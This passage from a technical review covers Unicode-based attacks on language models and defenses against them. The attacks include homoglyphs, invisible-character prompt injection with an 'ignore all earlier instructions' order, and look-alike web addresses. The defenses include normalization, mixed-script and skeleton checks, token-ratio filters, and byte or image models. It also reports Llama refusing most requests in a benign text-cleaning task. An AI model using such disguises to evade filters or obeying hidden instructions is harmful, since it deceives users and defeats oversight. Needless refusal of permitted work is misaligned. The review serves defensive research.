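The usual explanation is "mismatched generalization", a term that *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) takes from Wei and colleagues. A model learns to understand language from an enormous, varied body of text that includes misspellings, mixed alphabets and faulty encodings. It learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples, mostly in ordinary spelling. It may therefore understand an unusual spelling without having learned to refuse requests written that way.

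The explanation is plausible, but the support for it is mostly indirect. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports how well an open model resisted three kinds of disguised request, on a scale from 0 to 1. Before extra training, the model scored between 0.20 and 0.25. Training on one kind raised the score for that kind to at least 0.96, but the scores for the other two ranged from 0.18 to 0.55. Training on all three raised every score to at least 0.87. These results are consistent with safety training working mainly on the forms it covers, though none of the three disguises used look-alike letters.

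Mady and colleagues did use look-alikes in their experiment, and training coverage had a very large effect. But their classifier learned only to label text as human or machine-written. A chatbot has to understand a request, recognize that it is harmful and then decline it, and the alteration could interfere with any of these steps.

Sarabamoun found that models differed widely, and not according to size, which fits an explanation based on training. But the test began with only ten requests, and the models also differ in design. It also relied partly on keywords to decide whether a model had complied, so some apparent failures to refuse may be answers from a model that had misunderstood the request. Mismatched generalization doesn't explain those. A direct test, which none of these studies ran, would be to train the same chat model twice, with and without altered characters in its safety examples,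 and compare the refusals.

### Text that a model can read and a person cannot

Many tokenizers keep invisible characters, so a model can receive text that a person doesn't see. Someone could use these characters to hide an instruction in a web page, email or document, and a person checking it would see only the ordinary text.

In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) tested whether models follow instructions that people can't see. The name refers to the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs, because here only the program can read the hidden text. Each of 30 trivia questions contained a hidden instruction to give a particular wrong answer. A response counted as compliant if it contained that answer and not the correct one.

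Graves used two kinds of invisible character and four levels of help. At the first level, the model received no hint. At the second, its system prompt, the instructions that a developer gives a model in advance, said that certain invisible characters carried an instruction. At the third, the prompt also explained how to decode them. The fourth gave the same explanation, but the hidden text now told the model to ignore all earlier instructions. Graves ran every condition with and without a tool for writing and running Python code, and scored 8,308 responses, including some to questions with no hidden text.

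The table shows how often each model complied, averaged over both kinds of character and all four levels:

| Model | Without the code tool | With the code tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The tool makes such a difference because a short program can decode the characters exactly, while a model without the tool has to work out each letter from unfamiliar tokens. But the tool was not enough by itself: when models were given no hints, they complied in at most 1.1% of cases without it and 0–11% with it. With both the tool and the decoding rules, the most susceptible models complied in 98–100% of cases.

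The high figures therefore mainly measure whether a model can decode hidden text when its system prompt includes hints on how to do so. An attacker who controls only a web page can't add hints to the system prompt, so the results without them are closer to that situation. Graves argues that the hints could matter in systems where outsiders supply part of the prompt, such as a plug-in's description.

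The results also depended on the kind of character. With the tool and hints, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the instructions written in one kind and almost none of those written in the other. Claude Opus 4 followed between 48% and 68% of the instructions in the first kind and all of those in the second. Graves suspects that differences in the tokenizers or the training data explain this, but did not test it.

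Graves also concludes that the order to ignore earlier instructions made Sonnet 4 more compliant, raising the rate from 43.7% to 59.6%. This comparison is probably unfair, because the lower figure appears to average the first three levels, including the one without hints, where models hardly ever complied. The higher figure comes only from prompts with full decoding rules. Opus 4 and GPT-5.2 complied less often when given the order, even though those prompts also included the full rules, so the evidence that they resist such wording is stronger.

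The study covered five models from two companies, including Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which date from 2025. It doesn't show how models in use at the end of 2026 would respond.

### Look-alike web addresses

A web address can look like a familiar one and lead to a different site. Browsers have long defended against this, for example by showing an address with mixed alphabets in a coded form that looks strange. A chatbot that searches the web often fetches pages in the background, where the user doesn't see the address bar.

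*BEYONDGLYPH*, a poster by Miao, Li and colleagues at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, describes five kinds of deceptive address that get around checks for single look-alike characters. One kind contains only unaccented Latin letters, so a check for mixed scripts can't catch it. The team tried the addresses on 26 browsers, 12 social media apps and 17 language models. Every browser accepted at least one kind, and 9 of the apps opened deceptive addresses without a warning. All 13 language models that had web access in the test, including ChatGPT, retrieved pages from deceptive addresses.

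This is a different problem from the altered word on the gardening forum. The chatbot's software goes to exactly the address it receives, and it is a person who mistakes that address, or an answer based on the page, for something from the familiar site. Miao and colleagues recommend checking addresses in the retrieval software because retraining the model would not fix the problem.

The poster's test counts a system as vulnerable if it opens the address or retrieves the page without an explicit warning. This criterion is easy to meet, because such software is built to retrieve pages. The poster doesn't report how often a model presented false content as coming from the imitated site, or how often a user believed it. Seventeen companies acknowledged the findings, and OpenAI called them relevant to browsing with language models.

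### Laboratory results and real incidents

A laboratory success rate depends on the text, models and hints the researchers chose, so it doesn't measure how often real attempts succeed. Neither Graves nor Miao and colleagues report an attack outside their own tests. Graves cites a 2024 demonstration in which Rehberger, a security researcher, used invisible characters to make Microsoft Copilot expose data. Copilot is a real product, but the demonstration is not a known case of harm to a user.

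Real use of look-alikes against moderation is much better documented. The tweets that Cooper and colleagues collected date from February 2009 to December 2022, and the follow-up study found new look-alikes among them in each of those years. All the tweets were still online when the researchers searched for them, but that doesn't prove that the characters had fooled Twitter's filters, because Twitter might have allowed the same words in ordinary letters. The collection also can't show how common such posts were, because the researchers searched only for altered offensive words.

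These studies report no confirmed attacks on language models themselves. But none was designed to find such attacks, and hidden text is meant to be hard to notice, so some could well have occurred.

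## Cleaning and checking text before the model reads it

A service can clean or check text before its filter and its model receive it. Some defenses rewrite the text, for example by joining a separate accent to its letter or deleting invisible characters. Others only flag strings that look suspicious. Most defenses apply a fixed rule to each character, so they also change or flag some ordinary writing.

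### Five strings and seven defenses

The table shows what seven defenses do to five harmless strings. In café, the accent is a separate code point. The word nаive contains a Cyrillic а. The Hindi word कल has a Latin acute accent on its first letter. The word tea is in fullwidth letters, and Việt is ordinary Vietnamese.

| Defense | café (e + U+0301) | nаive (Cyrillic а) | क́ल (Latin accent) | ｔｅａ (fullwidth) | Việt |
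|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFC | joins e and accent | no change | no change | no change | no change |
| NFKC | joins e and accent | no change | no change | tea | no change |
| Removing invisible characters | no change | no change | no change | no change | no change |
| Removing combining marks | cafe | no change | कल | no change | Viet |
| Limit of four marks in a row | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
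| Mixed-script test | passes | flagged | depends on the data | passes | passes |
| Skeleton comparison | matches café with a single é | matches naive | does not match कल | matches tea if the look-alike table lists all three letters | does not match Viet |

Ideally, a system would convert café to its usual encoding, detect the Cyrillic letter and the stray accent, treat the fullwidth word as "tea" and leave the Vietnamese unchanged. No single defense does all of this. Removing combining marks repairs the Hindi word but damages café and Việt, because it removes marks that belong in a word along with stray ones. NFKC repairs the fullwidth word but doesn't change the Cyrillic letter.

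Together, NFKC and a mixed-script test with current data would handle all five strings. But NFKC would damage other text, and the mixed-script test detects problems without correcting them.

### Normalization

NFC is the safest of the seven defenses. It gives canonically equivalent spellings the same encoding, so a word list that contains café will match the word however someone typed the accent. It does not replace homoglyphs or remove stray accents.

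The opinion paper *Døñ’t Tòůčḥ Mý Dïąçŗıtīcs* (Gorman and Pinter, 2025) argues that developers should normalize all text consistently and usually keep its accents. It shows that even professionally prepared collections encode text inconsistently. One collection of parsed Hindi sentences encodes the word for "flood" in two ways, with the dot under a letter stored sometimes as a separate character and sometimes as part of the letter. Two Arabic collections store the marks on the word for "number" in opposite orders.

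Applying NFKC to this kind of inconsistent data produced the Hindi parsing gain mentioned earlier, from 87.09 to 87.38. The score is the percentage of words that the parser connects to the right word with the right label. Normalization therefore removed about 2.2% of the errors (0.29 of 12.91 percentage points), with almost no extra computation.

NFC and NFKC both split these Hindi letters into a base letter and a dot (the nukta), although Gorman and Pinter write that NFKC joins them. Their result still holds because the parser only needs each word to be encoded the same way every time. A large language model that has seen both spellings many times would probably gain less from normalization than this parser, whose design dates from 2017.

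NFKC can also make styled and fullwidth letters readable, as XGLM's results showed, but it removes distinctions such as superscripting. A service can avoid most of this loss by applying NFKC only to a copy used for searching or matching, and using the original for everything else.

### Invisible characters

A program can remove most hidden text by deleting every character that Unicode classes as default-ignorable, meaning that it normally has no visible shape of its own. But this also deletes characters that some languages need. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025), a technical standard on detecting deceptive strings, gives the example of the Persian word نامه‌ای, "a letter", which becomes نامهای, "names", without its zero-width non-joiner. In Sinhala, the name of Sri Lanka needs a zero-width joiner to display its first cluster of letters correctly.

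Deleting these characters from training data also affects the finished model and anyone who uses it. Gorman and Pinter cite a study of twelve South Asian languages that found Google's mT5 model had poor vocabulary coverage for some of them. Malayalam and Telugu use the non-joiner, and Marathi and Sinhala use the joiner, but mT5's vocabulary contains neither. Gorman and Pinter presume that an overly broad cleaning program removed both from the training data.

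The Unicode Consortium's standard offers a more careful rule for identifiers, such as user names and web addresses. It allows these two characters only in certain places:

- The non-joiner may separate two letters that would otherwise connect, as in the Persian word.
- In Indian and related scripts, the non-joiner may follow a virama, the sign that removes a consonant's built-in vowel, if another letter comes next.
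- The joiner may also follow a virama, unless a vowel sign comes next.

Tamil needs a joiner in only one case, so most Tamil sequences that the rule allows look the same with or without the joiner. The rule is also too strict for general text. It would delete the joiners that hold combined emoji together, and the standard excludes uses such as showing students the separate forms of a letter.

A newer proposal, *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant* (Freytag, Davis and Scherer, 2026), covers more kinds of invisible character. It responds to other organizations' plans to hide data in variation selectors, invisible characters that normally choose between two forms of the character before them, for example the black-and-white and color versions of an emoji. The proposal defines when an invisible character is misplaced, such as a variation selector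 with no suitable character before it, two zero-width joiners in a row, or a combining grapheme joiner that isn't between letters or marks.

Tag characters, which are also invisible, are misplaced unless they belong to a valid emoji, such as the English flag. Cleaning text by this definition would leave the Persian non-joiner and most emoji intact.

Freytag and colleagues want software to show a misplaced character as a missing-character symbol so that readers notice it. They cite the risks of spoofing and of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for a model in a text. But the model still receives the character, so the program that prepares the model's input also has to remove or report it.

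Unicode 18.0 adopted at least part of this work. The Unicode Consortium's draft release page, *Unicode 18.0.0* (2026), lists new definitions and requirements for variation selectors. It reports no significant changes to normalization. For the security standard, it lists only a clearer definition of one kind of combining mark and the removal of some outdated text.

### Removing combining marks

To remove accents, a program converts text to NFD, which separates the marks from their letters, and then deletes every character in Unicode's "nonspacing mark" category. Hugging Face's tokenizers library includes this procedure, which removes stray accents and heavy stacks of marks but also every normal accent.

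In Greek, νόμος means "law" and νομός means "county". Removing the accents turns both into νομος, so only the context can show which word the writer meant. GreekBERT, a language model for Greek, was trained on text without accents, and Gorman and Pinter suggest that this may explain its poor results in analysing word forms. They also report that colleagues who ran Hebrew without vowel marks through language-analysis programs often got errors that the marks would have prevented.

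Vietnamese loses even more, since bàn ("table"), bán ("sell") and bạn ("friend") all become "ban". In Hindi, the procedure deletes only some vowel signs, because Unicode classifies only some of them as nonspacing. नेपाली (nepālī, "Nepali") becomes नपाली (napālī), losing its e but keeping ā and ī.

The procedure also misses letters that only look accented. Unicode doesn't treat the Polish ł as an l with a mark, so Łódź becomes Łodz. Gorman and Pinter describe a more aggressive method that uses the letters' official Unicode names to replace ł with l as well.

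Removing marks is tempting because it saves tokens. Gorman and Pinter counted the tokens in one sentence or passage per language, with and without marks:

| Language | Llama | mBERT | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 63 → 62 | 61 → 60 | 57 → 56 |
| Arabic | 62 → 28 | 47 → 12 | 77 → 26 |
| Hebrew | 98 → 42 | 58 → 20 | 42 → 17 |

mBERT's figure for Arabic is misleadingly low, because its tokenizer replaced three of the unmarked words with the unknown symbol. Arabic and Hebrew writers usually omit these marks anyway, so removing them does less harm than in Vietnamese or Greek.

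Models sometimes handle text better without diacritics. Gorman and Pinter cite a test in which BioMistral, a medical language model, defined Romanian medical terms better when the user typed them without accents, as people often do. In their own small survey, the translation program MarianNMT mistranslated the Russian word for "falls" when it had a stress mark, but mistranslated another verb when the mark was missing. These are individual examples, but they suggest that a program should prefer the spelling that was common in the model's training data, with or without marks.

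A program can't reliably restore diacritics once they have been removed. In studies that Gorman and Pinter cite, systems that restore missing marks got just over 10% of words wrong in Hebrew and more than 40% wrong in Vietnamese. The Vietnamese figure dates from 2018, so newer models may do better. A service can avoid the problem by keeping the original text.

### Limiting the number of marks

Limiting the number of marks on each letter targets stacks of accents without affecting ordinary accents. The Unicode Consortium's optional checks include rejecting text with more than four nonspacing marks in a row or the same mark twice in a row. The Consortium sets the same limits for display names in e-mail addresses. Another optional check rejects marks that are invisible on their letter, such as an extra dot above an i.

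Very few texts in everyday use have more than four marks on a single letter, though fully marked biblical Hebrew can reach four. One letter may have a dot that identifies it, a second dot that shows the consonant is doubled, a vowel point and a sign for chanting.

The Unicode Consortium's optional Stream-Safe Text Format, which allows at most 30 marks in a row, can't replace this check because it keeps all the marks. Text with 30 accents on every letter passes unchanged.

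Neither limit detects a single accent on every letter, although the small models that Altıntaş and colleagues tested had great trouble with accented English.

### Testing for mixed scripts

The mixed-script test in *Unicode Security Mechanisms* looks for at least one script that all the characters in a string share. For each character *c*, it takes the set *A*(*c*) of scripts in which the character occurs, mostly from the Script_Extensions property. The test then finds the scripts common to all these sets:

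*R* = *A*(*c*₁) ∩ *A*(*c*₂) ∩ … ∩ *A*(*c*ₙ)

A string is mixed-script if *R*, the set of scripts shared by all its characters, is empty. The test flags nаive because its Latin letters contribute {Latin} and its Cyrillic а contributes {Cyrillic}, which have no script in common. Japanese normally combines several scripts, so the test treats "Japanese" as an additional script that includes them all, which lets ordinary Japanese words pass.

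Common and Inherited characters count as belonging to every script. This prevents constant false alarms from digits and punctuation, but also lets an Inherited accent pass on any letter.

Whether a program detects the stray accent in क́ल depends on the Unicode data it uses. The basic Script property classifies U+0301 as Inherited, so a program that uses this property will miss the accent. Recent versions of the Script_Extensions data instead list particular scripts for U+0301, including Latin, Greek and Cyrillic but not Devanagari. With this data, the test finds no script shared by all the characters and flags the word.

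Many services can't use such a strict test because people have good reasons to mix scripts. The Unicode Consortium therefore defines several levels of strictness. The "moderately restrictive" level accepts Latin together with one other widely used script, except Greek or Cyrillic. At this level, क́ल passes even with the newer data, because the accent counts as Latin and the word as Devanagari, an allowed pair.

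The test also misses deception within a single script. A Latin word with the digit 1 in place of the letter l passes because Unicode classifies digits as Common. The all-Cyrillic string "ѕсоре" also passes, even though it looks exactly like the English word "scope".

A check for mixed scripts can also flag legitimate text. The Unicode Consortium's examples of mixed-script names include Toys-Я-Us and HλLF-LIFE. An English article that quotes a Russian sentence would also fail if a program tested the whole article as one string, so a program should test each word separately.

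### Comparing skeletons

To find look-alikes, the Unicode Consortium uses a procedure that reduces each string to a "skeleton". Two strings with the same skeleton are confusable. For ordinary left-to-right text, the procedure has four steps:

1. Convert the string to NFD.
2. Remove all default-ignorable characters.
3. Replace each character with its prototype, the character or sequence that Unicode's look-alike table gives for it. A character without an entry stays the same.
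4. Convert the result to NFD again.

In "nаive", step 3 replaces the Cyrillic а with a Latin a. The ordinary word "naive" has the same skeleton, so the two match. The all-Cyrillic "ѕсоре" matches "scope" for the same reason, although the mixed-script test misses it. For strings with right-to-left letters, the program must first put the characters in the order they appear on screen.

A program needs a list to compare the skeleton with, such as existing user names or a filter's word list. Checking whether a string could look like anything in another script is less useful. The Unicode Consortium warns that this flags many legitimate words, because Latin and Cyrillic have so many similar letters.

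Unicode's table of look-alike characters lists 6,565 characters, according to paultendo's *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing*. The Unicode Consortium collected them mainly for identifiers and did not prioritize styled and fullwidth letters, so normalization handles those better. The table also misses some look-alike sequences. For example, the Tamil word "shri" has two spellings that look identical on common platforms, even though the letters that differ between them normally look quite distinct. How similar two characters look also depends on the font.

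Skeletons keep accents. This correctly distinguishes Việt from Viet, but it also prevents the procedure from recognizing a word with stray marks added, so क́ल doesn't match कल.

The Unicode Consortium warns that skeletons "should definitely not be used as a 'normalization' of identifiers". In a skeleton, the digit 1 becomes the letter l, so 11 turns into "ll". An m becomes r and n, so "modem" and "modern" have the same skeleton. Matching lookalikes this way helps warn someone about a suspicious name, but if a model received skeletons instead of text, numbers would be lost and different words could become identical. The mapping table also changes between versions, so a service that stores skeletons has to recalculate them after each update.

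A table designed for rewriting can avoid some of these problems by leaving ordinary Latin letters and digits unchanged. Cleaning text with a table of look-alike characters also worked well for Creanga and Dinu's detector of machine-written text.

### Restoring letters with a language model

A fixed table can't include every look-alike, and it doesn't account for the rest of the sentence. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried two ways of restoring words with a language model. In the direct method, the model replaced the disguised letters itself. In the indirect method, a program first replaced every non-Latin character with an underscore, and the model filled in the blanks.

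To test this at scale, they needed altered tweets whose original wording they knew. They collected 2,433 disguised spellings of 982 words from real tweets and put them into ordinary tweets, producing 29,846 altered tweets. They used 1,100 of these to prepare the prompts and the other 28,746 for the test. They also tested on the 700 real tweets from their earlier study, which people had restored by hand.

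The table shows the average cosine similarity between each method's result and the correct text, where 1 is a perfect match. The program Unidecode converts other scripts to Latin letters.

| Method | Altered tweets | Real tweets |
|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| NFC | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| NFKD | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Unidecode | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct | 0.89 | 0.65 |
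| GPT-4o-mini, indirect | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini, direct | 0.96 | 0.89 |

Normalization was useless here because most of the look-alikes were Cyrillic. Unidecode did better, but it converts letters by sound rather than shape, so it turns the Cyrillic с into s even though people use it as a c. On the real tweets, Unidecode still beat both Llama methods.

The direct method worked better for both models, which suggests they recognized many of the look-alikes. A blank gives the model less information. In 172 of the disguised spellings, every character was a look-alike, so the indirect method blanked out the whole word. It also left stray underscores in 15 of 200 tweets with GPT-4o-mini and 20 of 200 with Llama, mostly in hashtags.

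Both models also sometimes replaced letters in swear words with asterisks without being asked to. This is a serious fault in a program that prepares text for a filter, because it can hide the words the filter is meant to detect. Llama refused some requests, especially when the examples in the prompt contained offensive language. With one set of examples, it refused to process 95.1% of the tweets.

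The study's main gap is that Cooper and colleagues did not measure how often their method would damage ordinary multilingual text. They prompted the models to replace non-Latin characters, and the tweets were mostly in English. A message that quotes Russian or Greek contains many non-Latin letters that should stay, so the method is safest on text already known to be disguised English.

### Counting characters per token

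A filter can also use the fact that tokenizers break up unusual text. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, propose dividing the number of characters in a text by its number of tokens:

CPT = characters / tokens

In one example, GPT-4o's tokenizer turns 613 characters of normal English into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a simple letter-substitution cipher, the same text takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The filter flags text below 2.92 characters per token for this tokenizer, so it would flag only the enciphered version. The check adds almost no computation because the service has to tokenize the text anyway.

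Zychlinski and Kainan, of the software company JFrog, tested a filter on about 20,000 English prompts from seven public collections, encoding each prompt in five ways, including reversed text and a cipher. The filter's threshold ranged from 2.69 for Qwen 3 to 2.92 for GPT-4o. Over all five encodings, accuracy was 99.7% to 99.9% and the F1 score was 0.991 to 0.997. The filter worked on texts as short as about three tokens.

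The researchers don't report false alarms separately, but their accuracy figures give an upper limit for English. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the filter was 99.4% accurate on equal numbers of normal and reversed prompts, so even if every error was a false alarm, it flagged only about 1.2% of the normal prompts. However, the researchers appear to have chosen each threshold on the same prompts they used to measure accuracy, so results on new text may be somewhat worse.

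The test did not include homoglyphs or added accents, and a few homoglyphs would probably not trigger the filter. Suppose an English sentence has 96 characters and 20 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. If one Cyrillic letter breaks a word into three tokens, the sentence has 22 tokens, or about 4.4 characters per token. Falling below 2.92 would take 33 tokens, or about seven such words. Large stacks of marks should be much easier to detect, because each mark counts as a character and often needs at least one token.

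Zychlinski and Kainan suggest checking partly encoded text a few tokens at a time. They give one example but don't report how often this check would flag an ordinary name or product code.

The method has a much bigger problem with other languages. Zychlinski and Kainan found a "sharp drop" in its ability to distinguish encoded English from normal Chinese or Arabic, but they give no false alarm rate. The rate is likely high for Chinese, because most Chinese words have only one or two characters, so even a tokenizer with a token for every word would usually stay below the threshold.

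Their remedy is to identify such text first with GPT-2's tokenizer, which was built mainly for English. It usually splits a Chinese character across several tokens. Converted separately, each of these becomes at least one replacement character, so the pieces add up to more characters than the original:

ratio = (total length of the separately converted tokens) / (length of the original text)

Normal English has a ratio of 1. The three Chinese characters of 你好吗 ("how are you?") become six tokens, which gives a ratio of at least 2. A service could exempt texts with a ratio above 1 from the English threshold.

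This avoids many false alarms, but it leaves the exempt texts unchecked. Zychlinski and Kainan did not test encoded Chinese or Arabic because they saw no firm evidence that such disguises work on models. The ratio doesn't identify the language either, because an English message with an emoji can also have a ratio above 1. GPT-2 splits most emoji into several tokens.

### Giving the filter and the model the same text

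Cleaning text after filtering it can let a blocked word through, because the filter checks a different text from the one the model receives. Suppose the gardening forum from the previous section sends its posts to a chatbot and applies NFKC after checking them against the word list. A post with "orange" in fullwidth letters passes the check, and NFKC then converts the word to ordinary letters before the chatbot reads it.

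Removing invisible characters only from the filter's copy also fails, because the filter checks a harmless text while the model receives the hidden part as well. The safest order is to clean the text, check the result, and give the model exactly that result.

The order of the cleaning steps matters too. NFC can't join an e and its accent if an invisible character stands between them. If a program deletes that character after applying NFC, it has to apply NFC again to join them. Tokenizers can also change text after a filter has checked it. XGLM's tokenizer applies NFKC, so a filter for that model would need to apply NFKC before checking the text.

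The filter may still need extra copies of the text, such as an NFKC version or a set of skeletons, to find disguised words. These copies can help determine whether to block or report the text, but the model should receive the cleaned text with its accents and numbers intact. The service should also keep the original in case someone has to review a decision or restore something the cleaning removed.

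### When to report a problem instead of correcting it

A program can safely rewrite text if the change is known to preserve the meaning. Converting text to NFC almost always does. Removing a misplaced invisible character usually does too, but the program should record the removal if the character might have been part of a hidden message.

A Cyrillic letter in a Latin word is harder to judge because it may be a typing mistake, a disguise, a brand name or part of a password, and each calls for a different response. The program should report the word and leave it unchanged. The Unicode Consortium similarly describes a questionable character as one factor among several in deciding whether to warn a user, and suggests that people who register suspicious names be able to appeal. For e-mail, it suggests marking a suspicious address with a wavy underline.

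AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns that people can use tag characters to hide instructions in the input of AI applications. Unicode originally introduced these 128 code points as invisible labels for the language of a text, and some emoji now use them. AWS's published guidance describes how to protect applications with code or with AWS products. Removing tag characters would not stop the Cyrillic а in nаive or the accent in क́ल from reaching the model.

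## Models that read bytes or images, and training on varied tokenizations

Besides cleaning text, developers can change the model itself. They can have it read bytes or images of the words, or they can keep the tokenizer and vary how it splits words during training. The table shows how each kind of model receives three altered words.

| Text | Byte model | Image model | Tokenizer model trained on varied splits |
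|---|---|---|---|
| nаive with a Cyrillic а | D0 B0 in place of 61, other bytes unchanged | almost the same picture | unfamiliar tokens, but the model is used to broken words |
| café with a separate accent | 65 CC 81 in place of C3 A9 | the same picture, if the font places the accent well | different tokens, unless the tokenizer applies NFC |
| naive with a stray accent | all the original bytes, plus two for the accent | a changed picture | extra tokens, and often a split at the accent |

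A model that reads UTF-8 bytes still has to learn that Cyrillic "а" (hex D0 B0) can stand for Latin "a" (hex 61). A model that reads images has almost nothing to learn here because the two letters look alike in most fonts, but an added accent changes the image it receives.

### Reading single bytes

In tests by Altıntaş and colleagues, ByT5, which reads single bytes, handled homoglyphs well but handled added accents no better than other models did.

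Training a large byte model from scratch is expensive. In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) instead converted Qwen3.8-27B, a finished model whose vocabulary already contained all 256 bytes. They deleted the merges, which cut the vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384, and trained the model further for 178.6 hours on eight H200 chips. The table compares the two versions with step-by-step reasoning turned off.

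| Measure | Original | Byte version |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 79.4% | 78.1% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 81.9% | 76.2% |
| Letter and word tasks, English (CUTE) | 75.2% | 84.0% |
| Character and word tasks, Chinese (EXECUTE) | 81.6% | 93.9% |
| Choosing the Chinese character that sounds the same | 96.5% | 57.5% |
| English characters written per second | 115.4 | 24.3 |
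| Chinese characters written per second | 33.1 | 7.7 |
| Delay before answering 65,536 bytes of Chinese | 4.5 s | 29.6 s |

The byte version became much better at inserting, deleting and swapping characters. It also lost some of the original's information about Chinese characters, such as their pronunciation, because it had to relearn which three bytes make up each one. Step-by-step reasoning did not recover this information.

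The byte version takes about five times as long as the original to write English text, because each step takes about the same time but produces one letter instead of about five. Processing long inputs slowed down by more than their extra length explains, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to less optimized software. The byte version can also produce invalid UTF-8, so they added a program that blocks it.

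The letter tasks use correctly encoded text, so they show that the model knows which letters a word contains, but not that it can read a word with a wrong letter in it. The test most relevant to combining marks was copying one sentence in each of 22 languages. The byte version copied every sentence exactly, while the original model, with reasoning on, repeated tone marks in the Thai sentence.

When writing its own text without reasoning, the byte version failed in 11 of the 22 languages, including Hindi, Greek, Hebrew and Thai. In Hindi, it gave the capital of India as "Hindi". Zhang and colleagues blame the further training, which covered only Chinese and English. The test had only three items per language, but it suggests a conversion can harm performance in the languages that rely most on combining marks.

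### Reading bytes in groups

A model can save computation by combining bytes into groups before its largest part processes them. In *Byte Latent Transformer*, Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024) place the group boundaries according to how uncertain the next byte is, so groups are longer where the text is more predictable. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters this way, which Moon and colleagues describe as comparable to Llama 3 with 50% less computation when run. A homoglyph probably makes the next bytes harder to predict, so the model would use more computation on the altered word.

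Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, let their model, H-Net, learn the boundaries itself. A small network turns each byte into a vector, from which the model calculates two others, *q* and *k*. It then compares each byte with the one before:

*p*ₜ = ½ (1 − (*q*ₜ · *k*ₜ₋₁) / (‖*q*ₜ‖ ‖*k*ₜ₋₁‖))

A new group starts wherever *p*ₜ is at least 0.5, meaning the cosine similarity is zero or negative. With a similarity of 0.6, *p*ₜ is 0.2, so the group continues. H-Net's learned boundaries fall mostly at spaces, and they often stay between words even without the spaces.

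Hwang and colleagues trained H-Net and a model with GPT-2's tokenizer on the same text with the same amount of computation. They then altered the questions in HellaSwag. In this test, a model chooses the best of four endings, so guessing scores 25%. The table gives accuracy for the larger pair of models, in which H-Net groups its text twice.

| Text | GPT-2 tokenizer | H-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 58.0% | 62.2% |
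| All capitals | 43.0% | 61.7% |
| Random capitals | 28.0% | 44.1% |
| Repeated letters | 28.5% | 33.0% |
| Missing letters | 30.7% | 34.7% |
| Letters spaced apart | 31.6% | 31.1% |

About four fifths of H-Net's total advantage on altered text comes from the two rows with capitals. Capitals are a favorable case for a byte model because it has only 26 pairs of letters to learn, and nearly every English text contains evidence for them. Evidence that a Cyrillic а can stand for a Latin a is much rarer. None of the five alterations changes the alphabet or adds an accent, so the results provide little evidence about homoglyphs and stray marks.

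Newer designs have the same gap. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) reports better resistance to these five alterations in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. In *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026), a new byte-level design averages 29.00% accuracy across normal and altered HellaSwag text, compared with 27.73% for a standard one, and both scores are close to chance.

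Reading bytes also doesn't guarantee skill with letters. Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Bolmo*, converted the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 into a model of the same name that groups bytes. Bolmo averaged 75.1% on CUTE and EXECUTE, compared with 56.0% for Olmo 3, but three earlier byte models of similar size, all trained from scratch, scored only 47–49%. Bolmo's training text included 75 million tokens of exercises like those in CUTE, which must account for part of its lead. It still scored higher than Olmo 3 after Olmo 3 was trained further on the same text, so reading bytes evidently helped too. Bolmo did worse in mathematics, scoring 48.9% compared with 55.3% for Olmo 3.

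Bolmo also still partly uses its old vocabulary. It adds the embedding of the longest Olmo token ending at each byte to that byte's own embedding. At the end of "naive", this token could be the whole word, but if the "a" is Cyrillic, it could be no longer than "ive".

Grouping shortens the sequence but complicates the software. Hwang and colleagues estimate that, with their current code, H-Net may take up to twice as long to train as an ordinary model.

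### Reading a picture of the text

For an image model, a program draws the text in a chosen font and cuts the picture into small squares called patches. The model processes the patches in order, much as other models process tokens, and never receives code points. In *MIXAR*, Hu, Tai and colleagues (2026) trained such models, with up to 477 million parameters, on eight languages. The models output the next patches as images, and the researchers used a second model to read them.

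A patch holds about 1.6 characters of English, so the model needs about 2.4 patches for the text in one GPT-2 token. Chinese text takes fewer patches than GPT-2 tokens, because one patch holds a whole character, which GPT-2 splits into an average of 1.8 tokens.

Hu and colleagues replaced random letters in English questions with look-alike characters. When each letter had a 10% chance of being replaced, the MIXAR models kept 54–83% of their normal accuracy, while two models with GPT-2's tokenizer kept 26–56%. When the chance was 40%, the tokenizer models scored at or near zero, and MIXAR still answered several percent of the questions correctly.

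This advantage is clear but surprisingly small for a model whose input hardly changes. On bAbI, a set of questions about very short stories, the largest MIXAR model's score fell from 34.6% to 11.4% when the chance of replacement was 20%. It kept about a third of its normal score, as did the better of the two tokenizer models.

The font is a likely reason, since MIXAR was trained on text rendered mainly in one font and failed badly on unfamiliar ones. Some look-alike characters are rendered in a fallback font, and a slightly wider or narrower letter probably also shifts the rest of the line relative to the patch boundaries. Training on many fonts might help, but Hu and colleagues did not test this.

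*Pixel-KWS* (2026) gives stronger evidence that reading text by shape helps. It compares two programs that detect a typed keyword in speech, one taking the keyword as characters and the other as an image. When look-alikes replaced 67% of the characters, the error rate on the harder of two test sets rose by 31.3 percentage points for the character version and 11.2 for the image version. When digits replaced letters, as in "l33tspeak", the increases were 26.5 and 22.1 points. The image probably helped less here because a 3 only loosely resembles an E.

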